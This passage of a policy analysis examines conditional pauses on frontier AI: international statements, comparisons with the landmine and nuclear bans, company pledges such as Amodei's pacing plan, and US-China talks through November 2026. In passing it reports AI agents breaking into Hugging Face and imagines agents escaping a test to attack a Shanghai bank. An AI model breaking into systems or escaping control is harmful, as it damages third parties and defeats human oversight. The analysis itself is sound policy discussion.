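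The statement is not binding. The signatories "call for" mandatory testing but don't promise to pass a law requiring it, and they ask the UN's members only to explore an institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement sets no thresholds and creates no agency. It also has no joining trigger, because it contains no limit that could take effect once the United States or China joined.

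The last request comes closest to a danger trigger, but if AI crossed a threshold, it would only trigger a meeting, where governments would still have to negotiate any pause. That might save some weeks in a crisis if the thresholds and the list of attendees were already set. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has welcomed the idea.

The signatories could have gone further without anyone's permission. Canada and Germany could already cap AI training at home, and the Dutch government could attach safety conditions to the export of ASML's machines. They asked for standards instead, which suggests that they don't yet want to go first or can't agree on how.

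Commitments on military AI have been no firmer. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding set of principles, such as keeping humans responsible for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China both declined. At the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a similar document. So fewer of the other countries signed when both great powers declined, though the two texts differed and the numbers don't show why each country held back.

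In November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, to support another appeal. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the developers pledged to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Britain and Japan attended the meeting, but Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which falls short of a common limit.

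#### A coalition for supply instead of restraint

Six days after Macron's meeting, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that began in December 2025. The declaration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems far beyond human ability.

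The signatories say they will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks the industry relies on, according to VOA (2026). Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the announcement and text, lists five proposed working groups, none of which is assigned to limit what companies train. Two cover "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and the adoption of AI in important sectors, and the other three cover supply-chain cooperation, secure hubs, and security and resilience.

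Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this declaration and the September Call. The two are compatible, because a government can want both tested models and secure factories. But the middle-power agreement would require its members to restrict AI exports to the United States if it kept racing, and these three have just agreed to strengthen an American-led supply chain. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by criticising closed and exclusive groupings, so Beijing might also doubt the impartiality of a chip cartel with the same members.

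The countries with leverage over chips are also divided. The Netherlands and Germany, home to ASML and Zeiss, signed the September Call but not the San Francisco Declaration. Japan and South Korea, which supply essential materials and memory chips, did the reverse. Taiwan signed neither. A coalition to control the supply of AI hardware would need most of these governments, and so far the United States has organised them more successfully than advocates of restraint have.

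### What the nuclear and landmine bans changed

Campaigners for an act-first treaty can point to weapons bans that began without the great powers, such as the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty took effect in 2021 and now has more than seventy members, including Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa, which also signed the September Call. Its members may not host nuclear weapons or help anyone acquire them, and they have agreed to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing. Campaigners have used the treaty to persuade some banks and pension funds to stop investing in companies that make the weapons.

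The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has not removed any warheads from nuclear-armed states, none of which has joined. No NATO member has joined either. By outside estimates, China's arsenal grew from about 350 warheads to about 600 in the treaty's first four years. The treaty may have prevented later decisions that nobody can observe, but most of its members had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI cap confined to states without frontier developers would face the same problem.

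The 1997 landmine ban achieved much more. A group of middle powers led by Canada negotiated it outside the usual UN forum, where any state could have blocked it. It took effect in 1999 without the United States, Russia, China or India. Its members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines and cleared large areas of land. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, before new wars pushed them up again.

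The ban also affected some countries that never joined. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared, and in 2014 the United States restricted its own use of them to the Korean Peninsula. The treaty doesn't fully explain this restraint, because the United States had already suspended exports in 1992. American restraint was also fragile. President Trump lifted the 2014 restriction in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine.

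A treaty that takes effect before rivals join works well for landmines because each member gains from its own restraint. If Cambodia clears a field, Cambodian farmers can use it even if Russia is still making mines. Stopping a training run in Toronto may prevent some local harms, but it doesn't protect Canadians from a superintelligence built in Texas. A landmine treaty that covers 80 percent of countries can prevent a large share of the injuries, but an AI treaty with the same membership might prevent nothing if one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone.

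Neither ban tests the 2025 proposal's main idea, which is to penalize states that stay out. The landmine treaty has no sanctions for outsiders, and its members didn't control any part that Russia needed to make mines. The AI coalition would pressure outsiders through trade and chips as well as shame, so it could succeed where the nuclear ban failed, or provoke retaliation that the campaign against mines never faced.

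Members may leave a treaty when a neighbour that has not joined becomes threatening, as happened with the landmine treaty. Russia never joined, and it used mines on a huge scale after invading Ukraine in 2022. In 2025, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all gave notice that they would leave. Ukraine, still a member, announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for that. Finland, Estonia and Latvia were among the first to sign the September Call.

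## Promises and national laws that depend on what others do

Governments may need years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, but a company can make a promise within a day. Campaigners have therefore asked the heads of AI companies for conditional pledges, which are public promises, made outside any treaty, to stop or slow if others do the same. Governments can make such pledges too, as Russia did when it promised not to test nuclear weapons as long as the United States doesn't.

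A company's pledge works differently from a treaty with a joining trigger, even if the two use the same words. Under a treaty, a depositary counts the ratifications and announces the result, and the other members have legal grounds to respond if a state breaks the treaty. A company usually decides for itself whether its rivals have done enough, and if it breaks its pledge, it mostly loses trust. Customers or investors might sue over a false public statement, but a court would first have to work out what the company had promised, and the company could withdraw the promise before breaking it.

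A government's pledge can be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although France had signed no treaty on the matter. The court looked for a clear intention to be bound, which a government could more easily deny if it had attached conditions to its promise.

### Asking company heads to promise

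In September 2025, protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, wanted Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, to promise that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other developers also stopped. In March 2026, marchers in San Francisco took a similar demand to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Hassabis came closest to agreeing. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused, and he said he thought so. But saying he would favour a pause didn't commit Google to one. The condition was also very demanding, since a refusal by any one company or country would leave it unmet.

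The companies have been more guarded. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism through which developers and governments could slow down together, without promising to use it. It said "it would be good for the world to have the option to slow" (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic also planned to bring governments, researchers and rival companies together to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

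OpenAI published a different position the same week. It wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That is a reasonable view of who should have authority, but it also gives a company a reason not to make its own pledge.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

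On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison counted 1,324 by early August. The signatories included chief executives and senior scientists, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

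The signatories argued that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. They wrote that "industry, government, and society at large may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to The Next Web, they asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and governance that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

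The letter contains no conditional pledge. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the signatories wanted the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Those means would help to meet a readiness trigger, but even if Washington supplied every tool on the list, no company would have promised to use them.

The signers were also individuals, who can't commit their employers. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies. Their endorsement made it a statement of corporate policy but didn't oblige them to do anything.

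Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, as in the earlier worked example. It also shows that a company will sometimes pause alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training. He added in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt.

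### What Amodei offered alone

Dario Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he wrote that he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how a more capable swarm might cause catastrophic damage. He now believes that spending an extra year or two on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

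By pacing he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
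3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Their reports could make later pledges more credible, because a rival would no longer have to take Anthropic's word for what it was training.

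Competing AI companies that agree to limit what they develop may break antitrust law, so Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination will need government support. He still wants companies to start setting voluntary standards while they wait for legislation.

The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists four possible deals with China, which Amodei ranked from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, testing before release, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and a full pacing or pause. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so Beijing would be considering a joint slowdown with a country that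 was trying to hold it back.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He made one conditional promise, in a parenthesis, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition concerns danger, and Anthropic alone would judge whether it was met. Amodei never wrote that Anthropic would stop if its rivals did.

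#### The steps of November

The second essay also announced measures that Anthropic was taking without waiting for others. The company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable, though safety researchers could use the new model immediately. It had delayed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest and paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems during the delay.

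Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic accepted a 14-day wait on its own, about a sixth to a quarter as long. The difference is a rough measure of how much longer it would wait if its competitors had to wait too. If a company finishes a better model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of capability research for about 16 percent of the time before its replacement arrives, while a 90-day wait would keep it out for all of that time.

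The six-week delay was a bigger sacrifice. Amodei pointed out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *AI*, a newsletter article on the essay (Parekh, 2026). But he called all these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, so a rival can't count on Anthropic to continue them.

| What Anthropic did alone | What needs others |
|---|---|
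| Opened its offices to outside evaluators | A law requiring the same of every frontier company |
| Accepted a 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Delayed training by at least six weeks | Legal thresholds that block training when safety hasn't kept up |
| Paused the general release of new frontier models | Shared limits among companies, and an agreement with China |

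### How the other companies answered

Altman agreed within hours that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and he promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. He thought the company could work on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. He wrote that pacing didn't mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid, though "it should be slower than it otherwise could be".

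Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the full plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His suggestion would not address Amodei's worry that AI is speeding up its own development, because companies could still build stronger models and use them internally.

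Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support. But Hassabis had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive the month before to work on governance, including a public-private body that would set safety standards. His support therefore committed Google to even less than his answer at Davos had. Parekh also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who agreed, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, as a dissenter. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg is on neither list, although some Meta employees had signed the July letter.

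The exchange therefore produced one matching promise, on access for evaluators, which Altman made the same day as Amodei, without a treaty or a law. This is some evidence that a company can get a rival to follow by going first, at least when the step requires little sacrifice. Neither company offered to slow its research by a stated amount if the other did.

#### Objections to companies setting the pace

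Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. A shared speed limit would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. The November measures partly answer this criticism, because Anthropic accepted a delay that its competitors didn't have to match.

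Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, fears that a few powerful companies in one country would set the limits for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver". His company competes with them, but the concern applies to any pledge among "leading" developers, since smaller companies would have to follow rules they had no part in writing. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* adds that Amodei's proposals could head off government regulation, and asks who would choose the evaluators. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution says independent auditing will remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish their commitments.

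Amodei's second essay meets some of these objections. He asks Congress to require embedded evaluators and to let government or licensed testers block both training and release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should generally remain free to pass stricter laws, and that complying with a federal law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. These positions are hard to reconcile with the suspicion that he wants to avoid regulation, but they don't address companies outside the United States.

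Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" in today's world. She would make companies liable for the risks they create and restrict the electricity and water available to data centres. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin also sees competing incentives as a reason to doubt a slowdown will happen.

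### One pledge, four companies

Suppose three companies have each promised to stop "if all leading developers stop". Alder and Birch are American and have the best models in the world. Cedar is Chinese and four months behind them. A fourth company, Dogwood, is nine months behind and has promised nothing. If the others stop, Dogwood will keep working and close the gap by one month every month.

The pledge doesn't define "leading", and the outcome depends on what it means.

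| Who counts as a leading developer | Must the three stop? | How long the pause lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Any company within a year of the best model | No, because Dogwood counts and hasn't stopped | It never starts |
| Any company within six months of the best model | Yes | 3 months, until Dogwood is close enough to count |
| The three companies with the best models | Yes | 5 months, until Dogwood overtakes Cedar |
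| Alder, Birch and Cedar, by name | Yes | No limit, but Dogwood draws level with the best after 9 months |

Without a shared definition of who counts, each company will choose its own. Alder may stop training because it decides that Dogwood doesn't count, while Birch may continue because it decides that Dogwood does. If Cedar sees a leading American developer still training, it will continue too. Alder may then resume, and all three can claim to have kept their promises.

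The meaning of "stop" is just as uncertain. In November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new models but planned to begin training another in January. It had stopped if stopping means withholding models from the public, as Musk suggested, but not if it means ending frontier training, which Anthropic had only delayed.

Conditional promises can also deadlock. If each company promises to stop only once the others have stopped, none has to go first, and all can keep racing indefinitely without breaking a promise. A treaty that takes effect once the required states join avoids this by starting the limit for all of them on the same date. Companies could do the same by making their promises depend on the others signing instead of stopping. For example, all could promise to stop thirty days after the last named company signs.

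Someone would still have to check that each company had stopped. Evaluators inside Alder and Birch could report on those two, but they couldn't check Cedar unless it let them in. The companies also can't promise what their governments will do. Beijing might forbid Cedar to admit evaluators or order it to resume, and Washington could put similar pressure on the American companies.

The European Union's 2007 climate promise shows how much a loose condition can matter. The EU said it would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20 percent from 1990 levels by 2020, and by 30 percent if other developed countries made "comparable" cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The EU judged that others hadn't done enough and kept its target at 20 percent. It still had to make the smaller cut, so the dispute over "comparable" affected only the extra ten percentage points.

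AI companies could build their pledges the same way. Anthropic might keep its 14-day wait whatever its rivals do and promise 60 days once OpenAI, Google and xAI have all accepted 60. Outside evaluators would confirm compliance. The companies would need legal advice, since linked promises between competitors can look like agreements that antitrust law forbids. The pledges would also leave out China, but 60 days is a short enough delay that American companies might accept it anyway.

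### Laws that wait for other countries

A parliament can write a condition about foreign countries into its own law. Canadian statutes often let the government choose when they take effect. Canada could pass a cap on AI training now and instruct ministers to bring it into force once the United States and China had equivalent laws. Unlike a company pledge, the cap would bind companies in Toronto through Canadian courts. But Canadian ministers would judge whether the foreign laws were equivalent, and a later parliament could repeal the cap without notifying other countries.

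The United States tried a law of this kind in 1810, when Britain and France were both seizing American merchant ships. Macon's Bill No. 2 reopened trade with both countries and provided that, if one dropped its rules against neutral shipping and the other didn't follow within three months, the United States would cut off trade with the one that refused. France announced that it would drop its rules, subject to conditions. President James Madison accepted this promise, and in 1811 the United States stopped importing British goods, although France went on seizing American ships. A rival that wanted to trigger an American AI law could make an equally doubtful promise, and the president would again have to decide whether to believe it.

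#### The data-centre bill

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, proposed halting construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. They also proposed banning exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar laws.

Only the bill's export ban depends on what other countries do. The halt on construction would start whether or not China stopped building, and it would end when Congress passed the required safeguards. The bill would slow the growth of American computing capacity but would not cap training, so companies could continue to train models in their existing data centres.

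The export ban would partly prevent companies from moving construction to another country. An American company that couldn't build in Virginia might otherwise ship its chips to the United Arab Emirates. The ban would also give foreign governments that want the chips an incentive to join, because they could regain access by passing a similar law. It would put less pressure on China, which already faces American export controls and makes some chips of its own. A government worried about stopping alone could use the bill to penalise countries that continue, but the bill wouldn't protect it if those countries accepted the penalty and carried on.

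#### The superintelligence bill

Sanders introduced a second bill in early September 2026, this time to ban superintelligence permanently. According to NDTV, it would prevent the development of AI that can operate independently beyond human control. NDTV reported on 13 September that Sanders had not yet released the full text, and its description of the bill mentions no exception or expiry date tied to other countries' laws. A permanent American ban without such a provision would leave Chinese companies free to continue developing this kind of AI.

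Sanders called the September statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk a start, but not enough for an industry racing towards a cliff. He wrote that "Trump and Xi must negotiate a treaty to pause AI and ban superintelligence". He didn't make the domestic ban conditional on that treaty in his statement, so if Congress passed the ban and the talks failed, the United States would have stopped alone.

Amodei also wants Congress to act before China agrees, but he asks for less and relies on export controls to preserve the American lead. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If each required wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the next generation of models by the same amount, a six-month lead would disappear after two or three generations. The real loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

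Both of Sanders's bills would have to pass the House and the Senate. The president, who has rejected a slowdown, would also have to sign them unless Congress could override a veto. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

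## How the United States government has responded

In its main statements on AI between 2023 and early December 2026, the United States government never offered to limit training if China did the same. Officials have given several reasons for refusing limits.

A government might refuse any AI pause because it values rapid progress more than the added safety. It might reject international control because it doesn't want a UN body deciding what its companies build, but still be willing to make a deal directly with Beijing. Or it might refuse only to move before China. A government whose only objection is to moving first could safely sign a treaty that takes effect only once China joins, but one that refuses any pause would reject that treaty even if China had already ratified it.

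### Shared risks and separate rules under Biden

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, at a summit that Britain hosted. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks they share and to develop their own policies in response, which could differ by country, but they set no limit on training.

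In a speech in London the same day, Vice President Kamala Harris rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. Her government preferred to test models and collect information. It announced an AI safety institute that week, and President Biden had just signed the order that required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP but not to get permission for them.

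In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The resolution covers only civilian AI and isn't binding. One paragraph calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that can't comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The United States thus accepted that governments should sometimes stop the use of an AI system, but the paragraph doesn't cover the training of more powerful models.

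In September 2024, the Biden administration signed a treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the United States has not ratified. Article 16 requires countries that join to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but leaves the decision to each country. The convention requires only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, so it can take effect without the United States or China.

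Biden reached one understanding on AI with Xi Jinping, when they met in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States had already promised this on its own in its 2022 nuclear strategy, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match the promise. China did so six months later, though the promise required neither country to give up anything it was known to want. The two presidents announced no way to check each other's compliance. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

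The Biden administration was also trying to stay ahead of China in AI. Its October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security made leadership in AI development the first objective, and it repeatedly tightened controls on chip sales to China. At the two governments' first meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions.

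### Trump and the international bodies

President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

In February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. The declaration set no limits on AI, so signing it would not have slowed any American company. In a speech at the summit, which is the best evidence of the US government's reasons, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He also cautioned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes.

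In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, the administration objects that too many international bodies' efforts on AI have promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. It tells American diplomats to push back. But it also asks government experts to test frontier models for national security risks, and it recommends exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips. The location checks are meant to enforce export controls, though inspectors would need much the same ability to check a cap on training.

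Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He objected to control by international bodies, but two governments could agree on a pause without giving any such body power over it.

A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Although this system would use AI to check compliance with a weapons treaty rather than check AI itself, the proposal shows that his administration did not oppose every kind of international verification.

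The United States has objected even to UN bodies with no power over companies. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, to appoint the members of a scientific panel on AI that would only write reports. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Later that month, Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that the United States rejected global governance of AI, but the country joined China and dozens of others in endorsing the summit's voluntary declaration.

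### "Not going to be putting on brakes"

President Trump faced calls for a slowdown in September 2026, after Dario Amodei asked companies and governments to pace frontier AI. Within two days, Axios reported that Trump had rejected guardrails and said the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. He later said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). At the UN that month, Kratsios again rejected centralised international control.

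Trump's stated reason for being reluctant to add AI guardrails was that he wanted to preserve American leadership in the race, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That reason applies mainly to guardrails that would bind only the United States, and Trump didn't discuss joint limits in these statements.

On 29 September Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Within a week he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,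 to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

The accord's reported terms include no cap on training and no speed limit. A company could train a model ten times larger than its last one and still comply, as long as its controls, auditor and committee were in place. The terms also do not depend on Chinese companies accepting anything similar. The administration was therefore willing to go ahead with mild, voluntary safeguards without waiting for China. Its concern about falling behind applies to measures that would slow American companies down.

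### The talks with Beijing

Trump rejected guardrails in public while his officials discussed them with China (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue. Both governments worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

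Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led much of the American effort, wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from such groups. In a CNBC interview, he said the talks were possible "because we are in the lead" and doubted they would be happening if China were equally far ahead, according to Awesome Capital's blog post *Bessent* (2026). By that reasoning, the lead gives the United States bargaining power as well as being something to protect.

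The United States and China held talks on AI in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described them as the first American-Chinese dialogue on AI under Trump. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that earlier in September, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. That belief is a strong reason not to pause alone, but someone who holds it could still accept a joint pause if they thought the United States could detect Chinese cheating.

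Xi urged safeguards when he met Trump at the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Late the next day the White House published a fact sheet with two results on AI, which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes:

- a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, with the next meeting due by November
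- a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War "red telephone"

The fact sheet uses the administration's term "super intelligence", which again means AI in general.

If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and attacked a bank in Shanghai, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that the attack was an accident, which might prevent a dangerous retaliation. The company could go on training, because the channel only carries warnings. Berkowitz notes that the governments had not made clear which incidents the channel would cover or what they would tell each other. In mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

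In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent set out his plans for the next summit, in Shenzhen, China. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reports. The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

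This agenda included no limit on training, but parts of it could support a later one. Exchanging testing methods would be an early step towards the shared judgements that a danger trigger requires. It would also let each government learn how seriously the other takes the danger without revealing much about its own models.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rules took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi at the summit.

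The rules could matter a great deal to China. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing capacity by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Washington was trying to slow China's progress while American companies carried on. In the earlier worked example, that outcome is worth 4 to the United States and 0 to China. A government that thinks it can achieve this with export controls has less reason to offer a joint halt worth 3.

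#### One speech, two versions

On the morning of the meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes the speech at length, and News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) gives the same wording. But IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, reports that he opposed "robust regulation" rather than "globalist regulation".

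The two versions of Trump's remark suggest different policies. If he opposes "globalist" regulation, he could still accept American rules or a deal with China alone, but if he opposes "robust" regulation, he would probably reject both. "Globalist" is more likely to be correct, since more outlets report it and Trump often uses the word. In both versions he went on to reject anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, which could include any pause. He also called AI "almost completely good" and said its bad elements needed careful management.

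#### The meeting and the accounts of it

Trump and Xi then met for about an hour. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry also reported that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account describes no specific safety mechanism.

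A day later, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the same interview, he insisted that the United States "must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He considered American frontier models the best defence against Chinese ones, which he blamed for AI-based attacks.

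This understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, unlike Biden's, but its content is uncertain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese ministry mentioned human control of AI but no military limits. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article, asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation. If approving the operation is enough, a swarm of drones could choose every target by itself and both governments could still claim to have complied.

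The understanding may also change little about American practice. A 2023 Pentagon directive already required that autonomous weapons allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Frudd, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

At the White House on 20 November, Trump said the technology might be "too super", so he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was new for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated. At the same event, he said that "whoever wins SI wins" and threatened to penalise American companies that built data centres abroad.

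Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He had rejected "globalist" regulation a day before he announced the joint guardrails. The two statements are compatible if he mainly objects to rules made by international bodies and is willing to agree on something modest with Xi.

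#### Since the summit

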